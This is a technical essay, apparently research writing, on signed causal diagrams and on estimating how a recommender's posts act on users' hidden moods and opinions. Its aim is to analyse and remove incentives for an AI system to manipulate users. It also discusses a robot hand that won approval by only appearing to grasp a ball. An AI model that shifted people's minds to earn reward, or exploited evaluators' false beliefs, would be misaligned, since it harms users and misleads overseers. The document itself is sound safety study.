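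The recommender with two kinds of user has the same structure. The effect of political posts has no fixed sign, since they help with one kind of user and hurt with the other, and learning the user's kind determines which post to show. Renooij and van der Gaag also warn that a question mark on a combined effect is ambiguous. It may mean that the effect changes direction from case to case, or only that its direction is unknown.

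An analyst can sometimes refute the assumed signs of the arrows without measuring the hidden state. VanderWeele and Robins (2009), in *Properties of Monotonic Effects on Directed Acyclic Graphs*, prove that if every directed path from one variable to another is positive, the expected value of the later variable cannot fall as the earlier one rises, after adjusting for common causes. Suppose a platform assigns posts at random and political posts reduce clicks from 0.34 to 0.24. Then the three arrows cannot all be positive. The experiment doesn't show which sign is wrong, and a rise in clicks would have confirmed very little, because clicks rise whether *b* is 0.3, 0 or −0.03.

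VanderWeele and Robins use the same reasoning to look for hidden variables. In their example, smoking never lowers the risk of cardiovascular disease, all else being equal, and researchers suspect that some unmeasured factor affects both cholesterol and the disease. Without such a factor, the disease could not become rarer as smoking increased among people with the same cholesterol level and the same recorded background. A clear decline in the data would therefore show that the factor exists, provided the assumption about smoking is correct. Recovering an arrow's sign from data without assuming it is harder. *Sign Identifiability of Causal Effects in Stationary Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2026) studies that problem for systems with feedback, some of which have a hidden variable.

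Reasoning against the arrows is more error-prone. For about three decades, researchers mostly assumed that if *X* positively influences *Y*, then a high value of *Y* also makes high values of *X* more likely. Carter shows that this holds when both variables have two possible values but can fail when they have more. His example is a probe that measures temperature on a scale from 0 to 10. It is usually exact, but occasionally a fault makes it show a random value between 5 and 10. A reading of 4.9 must be correct, whereas a reading of 6 leaves a small chance that the true temperature is below 4, so the higher reading makes very low temperatures more likely.

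A mood questionnaire could behave in the same way if a few careless respondents always ticked boxes in the upper half of the scale. Mood would positively influence the answers, but a higher answer would not always be evidence of a higher mood. Inferring a hidden state from an indicator relies on the faulty assumption, while multiplying signs forward from a decision to its utility does not.

### Do minds respond in one direction?

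A signed graph is reliable only if its signs are correct, and giving a sign to an effect on a mental state is a strong claim. A chatbot might argue for a policy to 100 users, 50 of whom already support it. If the argument wins over 20 opponents but irritates 10 supporters into opposing the policy, support rises to 60. The effect is positive on average but negative for those 10 users, so it is unclear whether the graph should mark it as positive.

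VanderWeele and Robins give two definitions, and this case meets only the second. A *monotonic effect* requires that the argument move no individual in the wrong direction, but it moved the 10 irritated supporters that way. A *weak monotonic effect*, which matches Wellman's plus, compares only the probabilities, which went up.

No experiment could establish the individual version, because nobody can observe the same person's opinion both with and without hearing the argument. Support would also have risen from 50 to 60 if the argument had persuaded 10 people and provoked none. The weak version can in principle be checked against data, but only if the analyst observes every variable in the graph, which is impossible when one of them is a hidden state.

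Which version matters depends on the question. If a system cannot tell persuadable people from irritable ones, its incentive depends on averages, and the weak version is enough to determine the incentive's direction. Finding out whether the chatbot hardens anyone's views requires the individual version.

Even the weak version can fail once the diagram contains more detail. The recommender diagram of Everitt and colleagues has a node for the user's original opinion, which influences the later one. The arrow then gets a plus only if the argument raises support at *every* value of the original opinion. Support rises from zero to 40 per cent among the original opponents but falls from 100 to 80 per cent among the original supporters, so the arrow has no sign, although the overall effect is positive. The analyst cannot restore the sign by omitting the original opinion, because in that diagram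 it also influences the posts, through the system's model of the user, and a causal graph has to include such common causes.

Psychiatric researchers have made assumptions of this strength. *Minimal sufficient causation and directed acyclic graphs* (VanderWeele and Robins, 2009) simplifies a study by Hudson and colleagues to 300 pairs of obese siblings. The study examined whether manic-depressive disorder and binge eating have a shared familial cause. Among pairs in which one sibling had manic-depressive disorder, that sibling's binge eating was positively correlated with manic-depressive disorder in the other. The graph alone allowed this correlation even without a shared familial cause.

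Hudson and colleagues assumed that the separate genetic causes of the two disorders, and environmental causes such as a stressful school, did not prevent either disorder in anyone. Under this assumption and another about how certain causes interact, the correlation could be positive only if the disorders shared a familial cause. The first assumption would fail if some children lost their appetite under stress, so that a stressful school protected them from binge eating.

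Opinions with more than two values bring another difficulty, because a message can push people to both extremes. Suppose that 20 per cent of users are against a policy, 60 per cent are neutral and 20 per cent are for it, and that a message changes these figures to 30, 30 and 40. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average opinion rises from 0 to 0.1. If users click with probability 0.1 when they are against the policy, 0.5 when neutral and 0.6 when for it, the click rate falls from 0.44 to 0.42, even though users who favour the policy more are more likely to click.

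A plus has to hold at every threshold. The message makes people more likely to be for the policy but less likely to be at least neutral, so the arrow from message to opinion has no sign. Carter notes that redefining all the variables as binary can save the inferences in his temperature example. An analyst could do the same with opinion, but would have to decide where to divide the scale. Dividing it into "for" and "not for" makes the effect positive, because the share of users who are for the policy rises from 20 to 40 per cent. Dividing it into "against" and "not against" makes the effect negative, because the share who are not against it falls from 80 to 70 per cent.

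## How can anyone know which arrows are missing when one end is hidden?

The proof that a recommender gains nothing from its users' gloom relies on a missing arrow from gloom to clicks. Leaving out an arrow means claiming that the effect is exactly zero for every user and every post, whereas including it only allows for an effect. When one end of the arrow is a hidden state, nobody can test that claim by changing the state and observing the result, so it needs other support.

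### What the designers know

The designers' own choices settle some of the arrows, which is why Everitt and colleagues call the difficulty "partially alleviated". They don't settle others.

| Missing arrow | What could justify leaving it out |
|---|---|
| Posts → original opinion | The opinion came before the posts |
| Original opinion → posts (direct) | The list of the system's inputs |
| Influenced opinion → computed reward | The list of inputs to the program that computes the reward |
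| Gloom → clicks | Knowledge of how gloomy people behave |
| Posts → gloom | Knowledge of how posts affect people |

An engineer can confirm the first three without knowing any psychology. Everitt and colleagues base a proposed redesign on the third. The redesign rewards the recommender for *predicted* clicks, and the predictions come from a separately trained model of the user's preferences. The user's later opinion isn't an input to that model, so no arrow runs from that opinion to the reward.

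Even here the code is not quite enough. Everitt and colleagues add that the model must predict whether the *original* user would click, not one whom earlier posts have changed. Otherwise, even with a correct diagram, the system could still earn reward for the kind of post that changes people. They suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if users saw it on its own.

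The last two rows are different because nobody designed the reader. If the reward is a click, a rating or time spent on the site, it depends on what the reader does, and the engineers didn't decide how mood affects that. They can guarantee that posts have no effect on gloom only in special cases, such as a trial in which the company records a new system's choices but keeps showing users the old system's posts.

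### Two diagrams that fit the same data

When design doesn't settle which arrows are missing, even a lot of data may not settle it. The appendix to *Agent Incentives* shows that a diagram with an arrow from an intermediate variable to the utility can match one without that arrow under every policy.

It is easy to build such a pair for the recommender. Suppose every political post agitates the user and every apolitical post leaves the user calm. In one version of the model, users click if and only if they are agitated. In the other, they click if and only if the post is political, and agitation makes no difference. Whatever policy the system follows, and however many users it serves, both versions produce only two kinds of record:

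| Post | User | Click |
|---|---|---|
| Political | Agitated | Yes |
| Apolitical | Calm | No |

The optimal policy is to show political posts, which always get a click. The nested counterfactual keeps the political post but makes the user as calm as an apolitical post would have left them. This user clicks in the second version but not in the first, so only the first version has an instrumental control incentive on agitation.

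Even a perfect measurement of agitation, the hidden state, doesn't help the analyst in this example, because agitation never varies separately from the post. A calm user looking at a political post would be informative, but no policy produces one.

If a few users stayed calm after political posts, the analyst could compare their clicks with those of other users. That comparison would be sound only if nothing outside the diagram, such as tiredness, both kept those users calm and stopped them clicking. The definition of a structural causal influence model rules this out by making the exogenous variables independent, but someone has to justify that assumption for real users.

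A second pair of diagrams in the same appendix differs only in the direction of one arrow. If a user's opinion always matched a profile that the recommender reads, the records would be the same whether the opinion shaped the profile or an earlier feed based on the profile shaped the opinion. In the first case, a different opinion would have led to different posts, and the system can have a response incentive on the opinion. In the second, a different opinion would have changed neither the profile nor the posts.

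### Arrows that are almost missing

It is more plausible that political posts have a small effect on people's moods than that they have none at all. Even a small effect needs an arrow, and once the graph includes it, the theorem no longer rules out the incentive. The analyst has to rely on a bound instead.

Suppose that, for every user, replacing an apolitical post with a political one changes the chance of agitation by at most 0.01, and that agitation changes the chance of a click by at most 0.3. In a linear model with two-valued variables, the indirect effect is the product of the two changes, so its size is at most

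$$0.01 \times 0.3 = 0.003$$

clicks per post. Over a billion posts, that is up to 3 million clicks.

Such an effect can change the system's behaviour when the two posts are otherwise nearly equal. If the direct appeal of political posts is −0.002, a gain of 0.003 through agitation leaves them ahead by 0.001. The optimal policy is then to show everyone political posts because they change the mood of about one user in a hundred.

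A trained system could detect a difference that small, because telling a click rate of 0.401 from one of 0.400 takes roughly two million posts of each kind, and the system shows a billion. Researchers who might want to rule out the effect usually have less data. If they question 500 people after each kind of post, and about a fifth of them are agitated, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.05. A finding of "no effect" would then be compatible with an effect five times the assumed limit, or 15 million clicks. A null result can therefore support an upper limit on the effect, but it doesn't justify removing the arrow.

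The limit of 0.01 also has to hold for each kind of user, not just on average. Suppose political posts make half the users 0.21 more likely to be agitated and the other half 0.19 less likely, so the average change is 0.01. If agitation raises clicks by 0.3 in the first half and lowers them by 0.3 in the second, both halves click more. The average indirect effect is then 0.06, twenty times the supposed maximum of 0.003.

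The analyst needs only one of the two numbers to be small. Suppose 99 per cent of the reward comes from a prediction fixed in advance and 1 per cent from whether the user clicks. Then no change in the user's mind, however large, can alter the reward by more than 0.01 per post. This bound follows from the reward formula alone, so it covers even moods that nobody has thought to measure. It doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because the 1 per cent that depends on clicks still decides between posts whose predictions are nearly equal.

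### Moods merged and moods left out

A missing arrow also depends on which mental variables the analyst chose to include. Suppose posts make people gloomy and anger makes people click, but posts don't affect anger and gloom doesn't affect clicks:

posts → gloom

anger → clicks

Neither mood is on a path from posts to clicks. An analyst who uses a single node for "negative mood" has to draw both arrows, and they join up:

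posts → negative mood → clicks

The graph now admits an incentive on negative mood, although no model with the finer graph has an incentive on gloom or anger. This mistake is on the safe side, but it might lead a designer to reject a harmless system.

Total cholesterol is a well-known example of the same problem in medicine. Dong (2022) uses it in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* to ask when a variable is fit to serve as a cause. Total cholesterol combines one component that protects against heart disease with another that promotes it. In a hypothetical trial, patients kept at a medium level by diet have 20 per cent less heart disease than those kept at a high level. Dong argues that this result has no clear causal meaning, because different mixtures of the components can add up to the same medium level but have different effects.

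Merging variables can also hide a path if the analyst draws arrows based on measurements of the merged variable. Suppose political posts make some angry users gloomy instead, leaving the total number in a negative mood unchanged. A survey of negative mood would show no effect, so the analyst might delete the arrow from posts to mood, even though the posts reduced anger and therefore clicks.

Leaving a variable out is more dangerous when the aim is to prove that an incentive is absent. Suppose the true chain is

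posts → gloom → loneliness → clicks

and the analyst has not thought of loneliness. Asked whether gloom in itself makes people click, the analyst correctly answers no, and leaves out the arrow from gloom to clicks. Gloom now appears to be off the path, and the theorem delivers a false reassurance. The error lies in the question. An arrow stands for an effect that is direct *relative to the variables in the diagram*, so once loneliness is gone, gloom needs its own arrow to clicks.

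It's hard to be sure that a list of relevant mental states is complete. *Belief correlations with parental vaccine hesitancy*, a nationally representative survey of parents, found that even beliefs unrelated to vaccines or health predicted vaccine-hesitant behaviour better than demographics, social networks or scientific reasoning did. Someone listing the beliefs relevant to vaccination would probably not start with those.

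### A graph of beliefs about vaccines

Psychologists have tried to learn the arrows between beliefs from survey answers. *Articulating lay theories through graphical models* (Powell, Weisman and Markman, 2018) studied why people do or don't intend to vaccinate their children. The researchers wrote short questionnaires for 14 variables, including a preference for natural things, distrust of medicine, the belief that vaccines are dangerous, and the intention to vaccinate. They gave these to 1,200 people online and kept the answers of the 1,130 who passed the attention checks. An algorithm then searched for a set of arrows that would account for the correlations between the variables.

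Their final graph has 26 arrows, which leaves 65 of the 91 pairs of variables unconnected. The researchers let the search consider a link only if the estimated probability of a dependency between two beliefs, given all the others, was above 0.95. Weak or uncertain links therefore dropped out, and a missing arrow does not show that there is no effect. More complicated graphs generally fitted somewhat better, but Powell and colleagues wanted one that people could understand and use to plan health education. That was sensible for their purpose, but a proof that an AI system has no incentive could not rely on a missing arrow if someone had left it out to keep the graph readable.

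The directions of the arrows also depend heavily on assumptions. The researchers sorted the variables into four levels, from broad worldviews to specific intentions, and allowed no arrow to run from a more specific level to a more general one. In their graph, a scare about one vaccine therefore can't make a person distrust medicine in general. Lifting the restriction made little difference to the fit. Powell and colleagues found this promising because the data didn't conflict with their theory, but it also means that the data did little to support it. The restriction didn't settle the direction of three links, so the researchers chose those directions arbitrarily, as in the pair of diagrams that differ only in a reversed arrow.

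The graph still predicts well. For each of 226 participants they had set aside, the researchers predicted every score from that participant's other 13. Predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.825 on average, ranging from about 0.30 for the least predictable variable to 0.90 for the most. But reversing one of the three arbitrary arrows should not change these predictions, so their accuracy is no evidence for the arrow's direction.

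A weak correlation can be misleading, as one belief in the study shows. Powell and colleagues had hoped to encourage vaccination by correcting the idea that a baby's immune system has a limited capacity, but this idea had almost no correlation with the intention to vaccinate (−0.097). According to the graph, people who hold the idea are more inclined to think that vaccines strain the immune system, which discourages vaccination, but also that childhood diseases are severe, which encourages it. If the graph is right, anyone who left out arrows because of the weak correlation would have missed two real paths.

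Powell and colleagues wrote that the value of their model depended heavily on later experiments, and they have since run some. Weisman and Gibson report in *Modeling a network of beliefs surrounding parents’ endorsement of COVID vaccines* that a 2023 study by Powell's team found that such a model explained how people revised their beliefs after educational messages and outside events. They add that the team used the model to design a new message that improved attitudes to vaccines. This is better evidence for the arrows than predicting one answer from another, because the messages and events changed something in the participants' world. It supports the main paths through the graph more than it supports any particular missing arrow.

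Weisman and Gibson then applied the method to COVID vaccines, with 1,524 American parents. Beliefs about danger and disease severity had mattered a great deal for measles, but for COVID, beliefs about whether the vaccine works mattered most, and beliefs about severity mattered little. The data didn't determine the direction of six arrows, and Weisman and Gibson suspect that some of these involve a common cause they didn't measure. So even a well-tested graph of beliefs about one vaccine doesn't reliably show which arrows are missing for another.

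They also doubt that all the arrows are causal. A parent who thinks COVID often causes long-term harm to children may regard it as severe because that is what "severe" means. In that case, nobody could change the first belief without changing the second.

### Can anyone change one mental state at a time?

This difficulty may be more general. In the theory of causation behind causal diagrams, *X* causes *Y* if an ideal intervention on *X* would change *Y*. Following the philosopher James Woodward, Dong explains that such an intervention must cut *X* off from its usual causes, affect *Y* only through *X*, and be unrelated to *Y*'s other causes.

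Eronen (2020), in *Causal discovery and the problem of psychological interventions*, argues that interventions on the mind rarely meet this standard. They are likely to be "fat-handed", meaning they change several variables at once. They are also soft, shifting a state without fixing its value. A message meant to change a user's opinion of immigration may also make the user calmer or more trusting. Because mental states are hard to measure, researchers can't reliably find out afterwards what else the message changed. In the 2018 conference version, Eronen said more bluntly that there were no conceptual tools yet for drawing causal conclusions from such interventions.

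Experience supports his view to some extent. *A systematic review of the psychological distance of climate change* (2022) reviewed studies that tried to change how remote climate change feels to people. The checks on whether the manipulation had worked often failed, so the researchers could not be sure they had changed the variable they were interested in.

For a recommender, the objection applies only to the second half of the path, from opinion to clicks. Eronen distinguishes psychological causes from non-psychological ones. A post is a non-psychological cause, and a platform can assign posts at random without first changing anyone's mental state, so an experiment can test the arrow from posts to opinion if there is a usable indicator of opinion. Opinion is a psychological cause, so to test the arrow from opinion to clicks, someone would have to change the opinion and nothing else.

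The nested counterfactual also changes only the opinion and leaves the actual post's effect on mood unchanged. If opinions and moods can't change separately, the counterfactual may not describe anything.

The model's functions define a click rate even for combinations of post, opinion and mood that never occur. This doesn't solve the problem, because two functions for clicks could differ only on those combinations, and someone would still have to explain what makes one right and the other wrong.

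Dong gives a partial answer. An ideal intervention has to be conceivable, but it doesn't have to be feasible. We can use Newtonian mechanics to work out how the tides would change if the moon were twice as far away. Psychology has few laws of that kind, so we have to rely on knowledge of mechanisms, which may give only the direction of an effect. Dong also warns that a variable's total effect can be well defined and measurable even when its direct effect can't be isolated, because the intermediate variables were at work in all the available data. An instrumental control incentive depends on an effect through one particular variable, which is difficult to isolate for the same reason.

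*Interventionism and mental surgery* (Kaiserman, 2018) discusses a related worry raised by the philosopher John Campbell. Campbell holds that interventionism needs amending before it can apply to psychology, because it requires interventions to be "surgical". Cutting a belief off from its usual causes would mean cutting it off from the person's own reasons. The nested counterfactual is a little less strange, because it gives users an opinion they would have reached themselves after reading another post, rather than an arbitrary one.

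Other philosophers see no deep obstacle. Rescorla (2018), in *An interventionist approach to psychological explanation*, argues that scientific psychology already explains behaviour by specifying what would have happened if an intervention had altered a person's psychological states, and takes examples from research on perception. Eronen himself, in *Interventionism for the Intentional Stance*, argues that beliefs and desires are real causes in this sense. His objection is about how researchers could discover what a belief causes, and he suggests that psychologists might look more for robust patterns that are not causal. Such patterns would be of little use for analysing incentives, because two recommenders can show exactly the same patterns and have different incentives.

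An analyst can also avoid the problem by not separating the states. If opinion and mood always move together, one node can represent both, or even the user's whole state of mind after seeing the posts. The analyst then does not have to imagine changing an opinion while leaving a mood alone. As with any merged variable, the diagram may admit an incentive that a finer one would rule out. But if no path runs from the posts through the whole state of mind to the reward, then none runs through any part of it, however psychologists divide it up.

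A reward that a program computes from inputs fixed in advance can meet this condition, but a reward based on clicks can't, because the user decides whether to click. The user's state of mind as a whole is therefore always on the path, and any proof that one part of it is off the path has to rely on psychology.

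## Can the strength and direction of an influence on a hidden state be recovered from data?

Records of posts and clicks don't identify the indirect effect through agitation, even if the platform assigns posts at random, and sometimes they don't identify even its sign. The recommender with *b* = 0.3 has a click rate of 0.60 for political posts and 0.46 for apolitical ones, and two other recommenders have the same click rates. In all three, political posts agitate 60 per cent of users and apolitical posts 20 per cent, and the click rate is a base rate plus *bA* + *cP*.

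| Base rate | *b* | *c* | Political post | Apolitical post | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| 0.46 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0 |
| 0.52 | −0.3 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.46 | −0.12 |

Agitation accounts for most of the political posts' 0.14 advantage in the first model, accounts for none of it in the second, and reduces it in the third.

Infinitely many such models exist. For any *b* between −0.575 and 0.675, a base rate of 0.46 − 0.2*b* and a direct appeal of 0.14 − 0.4*b* reproduce both click rates. Outside those limits, some group of users would have to click with a probability below 0 or above 1. The example also makes the problem easier by assuming that the analyst knows the agitation rates of 60 and 20 per cent, which aren't recorded on a platform that logs only posts and clicks.

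### Agitated or calm?

Suppose a statistical program sorts users into two hidden states, 1 and 2. It estimates that political posts put 60 per cent of users in state 1, that apolitical posts put 20 per cent there, and that users in state 1 are 30 percentage points more likely to click. An analyst who takes state 1 to be agitation concludes that political posts agitate people and that agitated people click more. One who takes it to be calm concludes that political posts calm people and that calm people click more. Switching between these readings reverses the signs of the arrows into and out of agitation, but the predicted data stay the same.

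The indirect effect is 0.12 on both readings because reversing both signs leaves their product unchanged. An analyst can therefore know exactly how much the system gains through a hidden state without knowing whether it gains by upsetting people or soothing them.

To settle that, the analyst needs an anchor, an indicator whose orientation is known in advance. If agitated users are more likely than calm ones to say yes to "Do you feel agitated?", then the state with more yes answers is agitation. Many signals platforms already collect would make poor anchors. For example, a comment full of exclamation marks may come from someone furious or someone delighted. Researchers who estimated the preferences of Twitter users also relied on an anchor.

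A state with many levels needs a unit as well as an orientation. If the analyst doubles every value on a mood scale, the posts' effect on mood doubles and the effect of one unit of mood on clicks halves. An anchor such as a ten-point questionnaire can supply the unit, but the unit is then only as meaningful as one point on that questionnaire.

### A question of known accuracy

An anchor doesn't have to be accurate, but its errors distort the estimate. Suppose that, in the recommender example with *b* = 0.3, the platform asks every user after the post whether they feel agitated. Agitated users say yes 80 per cent of the time and calm users 10 per cent. The share who say yes is 0.52 after political posts (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1) and 0.24 after apolitical ones.

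An analyst who treats the answers as the mood itself underestimates two effects. Political posts appear to raise agitation by 0.28, but the true figure is 0.40. Among users shown political posts, those who say yes click at a rate of 0.697 and those who say no at 0.495, so agitation appears to raise the chance of a click by 0.202, when the true figure is 0.3. Multiplying 0.28 by 0.202 gives an indirect effect of 0.057, less than half the true value of 0.12.

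If the analyst knows the error rates, the correction is simple algebra. In any group of users, the share *r* who say yes and the share *q* who are agitated satisfy

$$r = 0.8q + 0.1(1-q), \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \frac{r - 0.1}{0.7}.$$

This turns 0.52 and 0.24 back into 0.60 and 0.20. It also works for the users who clicked. Among those who clicked after political posts, 60.4 per cent say yes, so 72 per cent were agitated. Since 60 per cent of all users shown political posts clicked, 43.2 per cent were agitated and clicked, and 16.8 per cent were calm and clicked. Dividing by the shares of users who were agitated and calm gives click rates of 0.72 (0.432 ÷ 0.6) and 0.42 (0.168 ÷ 0.4), which differ by the correct 0.3.

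Pearl (2012), in *On Measurement Bias in Causal Inference*, calls this kind of correction effect restoration. In his main case, the hidden variable is a common cause of the treatment and the outcome, and a noisy measurement of it is available. Kuroki and Pearl (2014), in *Measurement bias and effect restoration in causal inference*, derive conditions under which such measurements are enough to recover an effect, with or without an outside study to supply the error rates. The same inversion works for a hidden state that lies between the post and the click, provided that errors in the answers depend only on the user's mood, not on which post they saw or whether they clicked.

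Outside studies are one source of error rates. Oktay, Atrey and Jensen (2019) learn a model from a second data set and use it to restore a variable that the main study measured badly. For the recommender, researchers could collect the second data set in a laboratory by establishing each volunteer's mood through long interviews and then asking the platform's one-line question. The analyst then has to assume that people answer the question as accurately in everyday settings, such as on a train, as volunteers do in the laboratory.

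### Learning the accuracy from other indicators

An analyst can use several imperfect indicators of the same state to work out how accurate each one is. Suppose the platform also has heart-rate readings from users' watches, which are high for 70 per cent of agitated users and 20 per cent of calm ones. It also asks a second question, to which 90 per cent of agitated users and 30 per cent of calm ones say yes. The analyst knows none of these percentages but can compute the covariance of each pair of indicators, a measure of how much they vary together.

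If nothing but agitation connects the indicators, then among users who saw the same kind of post

$$\mathrm{cov}(W_i, W_j) = \delta_i\,\delta_j\,q(1-q),$$

where $\delta_i$ is the gap between agitated and calm users in the chance that indicator *i* is positive. After political posts, the covariances are 0.084 for the original question and heart rate, 0.1008 for the two questions, and 0.072 for heart rate and the second question. Multiplying the two that involve the original question and dividing by the third gives

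$$\frac{0.084 \times 0.1008}{0.072} = 0.1176 = \delta_1^2\,q(1-q).$$

This is the part of the variance in the original answers that comes from agitation. Their total variance is 0.52 × 0.48 = 0.2496, so agitation accounts for 47 per cent of it. Dividing the naive indirect effect of 0.057 by 0.47 gives the true value of 0.12 and doesn't require estimating the error rates separately.

The gap $\delta_1$ appears only as a square, so its sign cannot be recovered. Even with a hundred indicators, an analyst would need to know the orientation of at least one of them.

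Indicators of the same hidden state often have other causes in common. Some people say yes to almost anything, which makes answers to two survey questions agree more often than they would if mood were their only shared cause. The original question then looks more accurate than it is, and the corrected indirect effect comes out too small. Combining a survey answer with a heart-rate reading is therefore safer than adding more questions to the same survey.

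### Proxies for a hidden mediator

A mediator is a variable that carries part of one variable's effect on another, as agitation does here. Ghassami, Yang and colleagues (2021) prove in *Causal Inference with Hidden Mediators* that two suitable indicators, which they call proxies, can be enough to identify the indirect effect through an unobserved mediator. Their theorem doesn't require error rates or a two-valued mediator.

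For the recommender, the proxies can be the answer to the original question and the heart-rate reading. The analyst starts with users who saw political posts and splits them by heart rate:

| Heart rate | Say they are agitated | Click |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.688 | 0.672 |
| Normal | 0.352 | 0.528 |

Between the two rows, the share of yes answers changes by 0.336 and the click rate by 0.144. A change of 1 in the share of yes answers therefore goes with a change of 0.144 ÷ 0.336 = 0.43 in the click rate. Apolitical posts reduce the share of yes answers by 0.28 compared with political ones, so the indirect effect is 0.28 × 0.43 = 0.12.

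In general, the analyst looks for a "bridge function" *h* of the answer *W* that has the same average as clicks *Y* at every value of the heart rate *Z*:

$$E[Y \mid Z, \text{political}] = E[h(W) \mid Z, \text{political}].$$

Averaging *h* over the answers that people give after *apolitical* posts yields 0.48, which is the nested counterfactual.

The theorem places different conditions on the two proxies. The answer must depend only on the user's agitation, so neither the post nor the heart rate may affect it in any other way. The heart rate may depend directly on the post, but it must be unrelated to clicks among equally agitated users who saw the same post. Users' background characteristics, such as age, may affect any of these variables as long as the platform records them.

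The proxies must also vary enough to distinguish the state's possible values. Suppose users can be calm, annoyed or furious, but heart rate is recorded only as high or normal. The two heart-rate groups give only two equations for three unknowns, the click rates of the three moods. The calculation would still produce a number, because a yes-or-no answer and a two-valued heart rate always give a bridge function if they are correlated. The analyst couldn't tell from the output that there was a third mood.

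Even with good proxies, researchers must still assume that no unrecorded factor, such as tiredness, affects both mood and clicks. Ghassami and colleagues also need a stronger independence condition, about how a user would click after one post and how they would feel after another. No experiment can test this condition directly. *Proximal Identification and Estimation in Front-Door Causal Structures with Unobserved Confounding* (2026) addresses the case where an unmeasured factor does affect the mediator. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) extends proxy methods towards effects along chosen paths.

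A hidden mood is easier to deal with when it comes before the recommendation. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Deconfounded Causal Collaborative Filtering*, consider a mood that affects both which song a user encounters and how they rate it. They want to estimate the song's own effect on the rating, so they need to remove the mood's influence. Their method estimates an item's effect through its fixed features, such as a laptop's colour or memory, which no user's mood can alter. It leaves out features such as sales rank, which depend on what users do. If the fixed features carry all of the item's effect, the method removes the influence of mood without estimating anyone's mood. An analyst studying an instrumental control incentive on agitation can't set the hidden state aside in this way, because the effect they want to estimate passes through agitation.

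### When the system changes the answers

Every correction so far assumes that people in the same mood answer the same way after either kind of post. An AI system can easily break that assumption. For example, political posts full of angry people may make anger seem normal and easier to admit.

Suppose political and apolitical posts both leave 60 per cent of users agitated. After political posts, 80 per cent of agitated users and 10 per cent of calm users answer yes, as before. After apolitical posts, only 40 per cent of agitated users and no calm users answer yes. The overall shares of yes answers are 0.52 and 0.24, as in the original example. The two-proxy calculation uses nothing else from the apolitical group, so it again returns an indirect effect of 0.12. The true value is zero, because the type of post changes only how people answer.

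Because the two proxies must meet different requirements, exchanging their roles may solve the problem. A self-report that the post has distorted can still be used to split the users who saw political posts, as long as giving the answer doesn't itself affect clicking. Heart rate is then used to compare the posts. If political posts do agitate people, high readings are 0.20 more common after them, and multiplying that difference by 0.6 clicks per unit gives an indirect effect of 0.12. If the posts affect only the answers, high readings are equally common after both and the estimate is zero. This works only if the posts don't raise heart rate in some other way, such as through excitement.

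Conversations make the problem worse. A support chatbot that encourages people to name their feelings may teach a user to say "anxious" where they used to say "busy". This raises their anxiety score, though they may also have become more anxious. On a graded scale, the average answer is the average mood plus the average effect of people's answering habits, and the data contain only the sum. Extra questions don't separate the two parts if the chatbot shifts all the answers equally. If it shifts only some, different questions will give different estimates of how much the mood has changed, which shows that something is wrong but not which estimate is right.

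Researchers can test for the problem more directly by asking both users and non-users of the chatbot to rate the mood of a stranger described in a short passage. Everyone reads the same passage, so if users rate the stranger as more anxious than non-users do, the chatbot has probably changed how they use the scale.

### Identified, but only up to a transformation

Recommender researchers sometimes claim that their method identifies users' hidden preferences. This claim can be correct even if the method doesn't recover the strength or direction of an influence on those preferences. Li, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Debiased Model-based Interactive Recommendation*, model a user's preference as hidden numbers that change over time under the influence of the user's friends. They prove that, under their assumptions, the method recovers each number up to an invertible function. If the true value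 is *s*, the method finds *h*(*s*) for some function *h* that never gives two different values the same result.

The function *h* could be −*s*, so a rising estimate may mean a falling preference. It could also be *s*³, which keeps the order of the values but not the distances between them. Suppose one user's support for a party goes from 1 to 3 and another's goes from 5 to 4. The average change is +0.5, but on the cubed scale the changes are +26 and −61, which average −17.5. Even an analyst who has anchored the direction can't tell from the recovered values whether the average user moved towards the party or away from it.

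The theorem also requires 2*n* + 1 sufficiently different states of the social network for a preference with *n* components, which comes to 129 for the program's 64-component hidden state. The proof assumes that a user's preference stays partly random once its causes are given, but in the program, those causes determine it completely. So the proof doesn't straightforwardly cover the model that Li and colleagues tested.

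The method can still recommend well. In tests with simulated users built from the records of Ciao, a review site, 50 per cent of its top 20 recommendations were hits, compared with 48 per cent for the best competing method. A recommender doesn't need the true scale, because the part that predicts feedback is fitted to whatever scale the other part produces. Good predictions are therefore no evidence that a "preference shift" on the recovered scale has the size or direction it appears to have.

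### What an evaluator believed

Feedback from a human evaluator depends on two hidden states, the evaluator's values and their belief about what the AI has done. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Some evaluators watching a video approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because they thought it was holding the ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes crediting such approval to grasping, the behaviour the evaluators believed they saw.

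Their model describes any behaviour by how strongly certain features are present in it. The evaluator attaches a value *R* to each feature $\omega$ and scores what they see as

$$\text{score} = \sum_{\omega} \epsilon_\omega R_\omega,$$

where $\epsilon_\omega$ is the strength the evaluator *believes* the feature to have. The true worth of the behaviour uses the actual strengths $\lambda_\omega$ with the same values. The analyst knows the features, their actual strengths, the beliefs and the scores, and has to work out the values.

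In one of their examples, an evaluator sees four blocks of code and cares about four features. The scores below are invented and assume that the evaluator values a vulnerability at −5, a syntax error at −2, simplicity at 1 and validity at 3.

| Block | Vulnerability | Syntax error | Simplicity | Validity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
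| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The feature columns show what the evaluator perceives. Block D contains a vulnerability, but the evaluator hasn't noticed it. The scores determine three of the values but don't constrain the value of a vulnerability, so −5 and +5 fit equally well. An AI trained on a value of +5 would try to write vulnerable code.

An analyst who assumed that the evaluator *had* noticed the flaw in block D would get a definite but wrong answer. Validity is worth 3 and the block scored 3, so a vulnerability would seem to be worth nothing.

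Lang and Forré define the ambiguity as every difference in the worth of actual behaviour that could result from changing the values without changing any score. The ambiguity disappears if the feature list of every possible behaviour is a weighted combination of feature lists that the evaluator has perceived. In the example, one more block is enough to remove it. If the evaluator sees a valid block with a vulnerability they notice, and gives it −2, the value of a vulnerability must be −5. The evaluator is still wrong about block D, but this does no harm as long as the analyst knows it.

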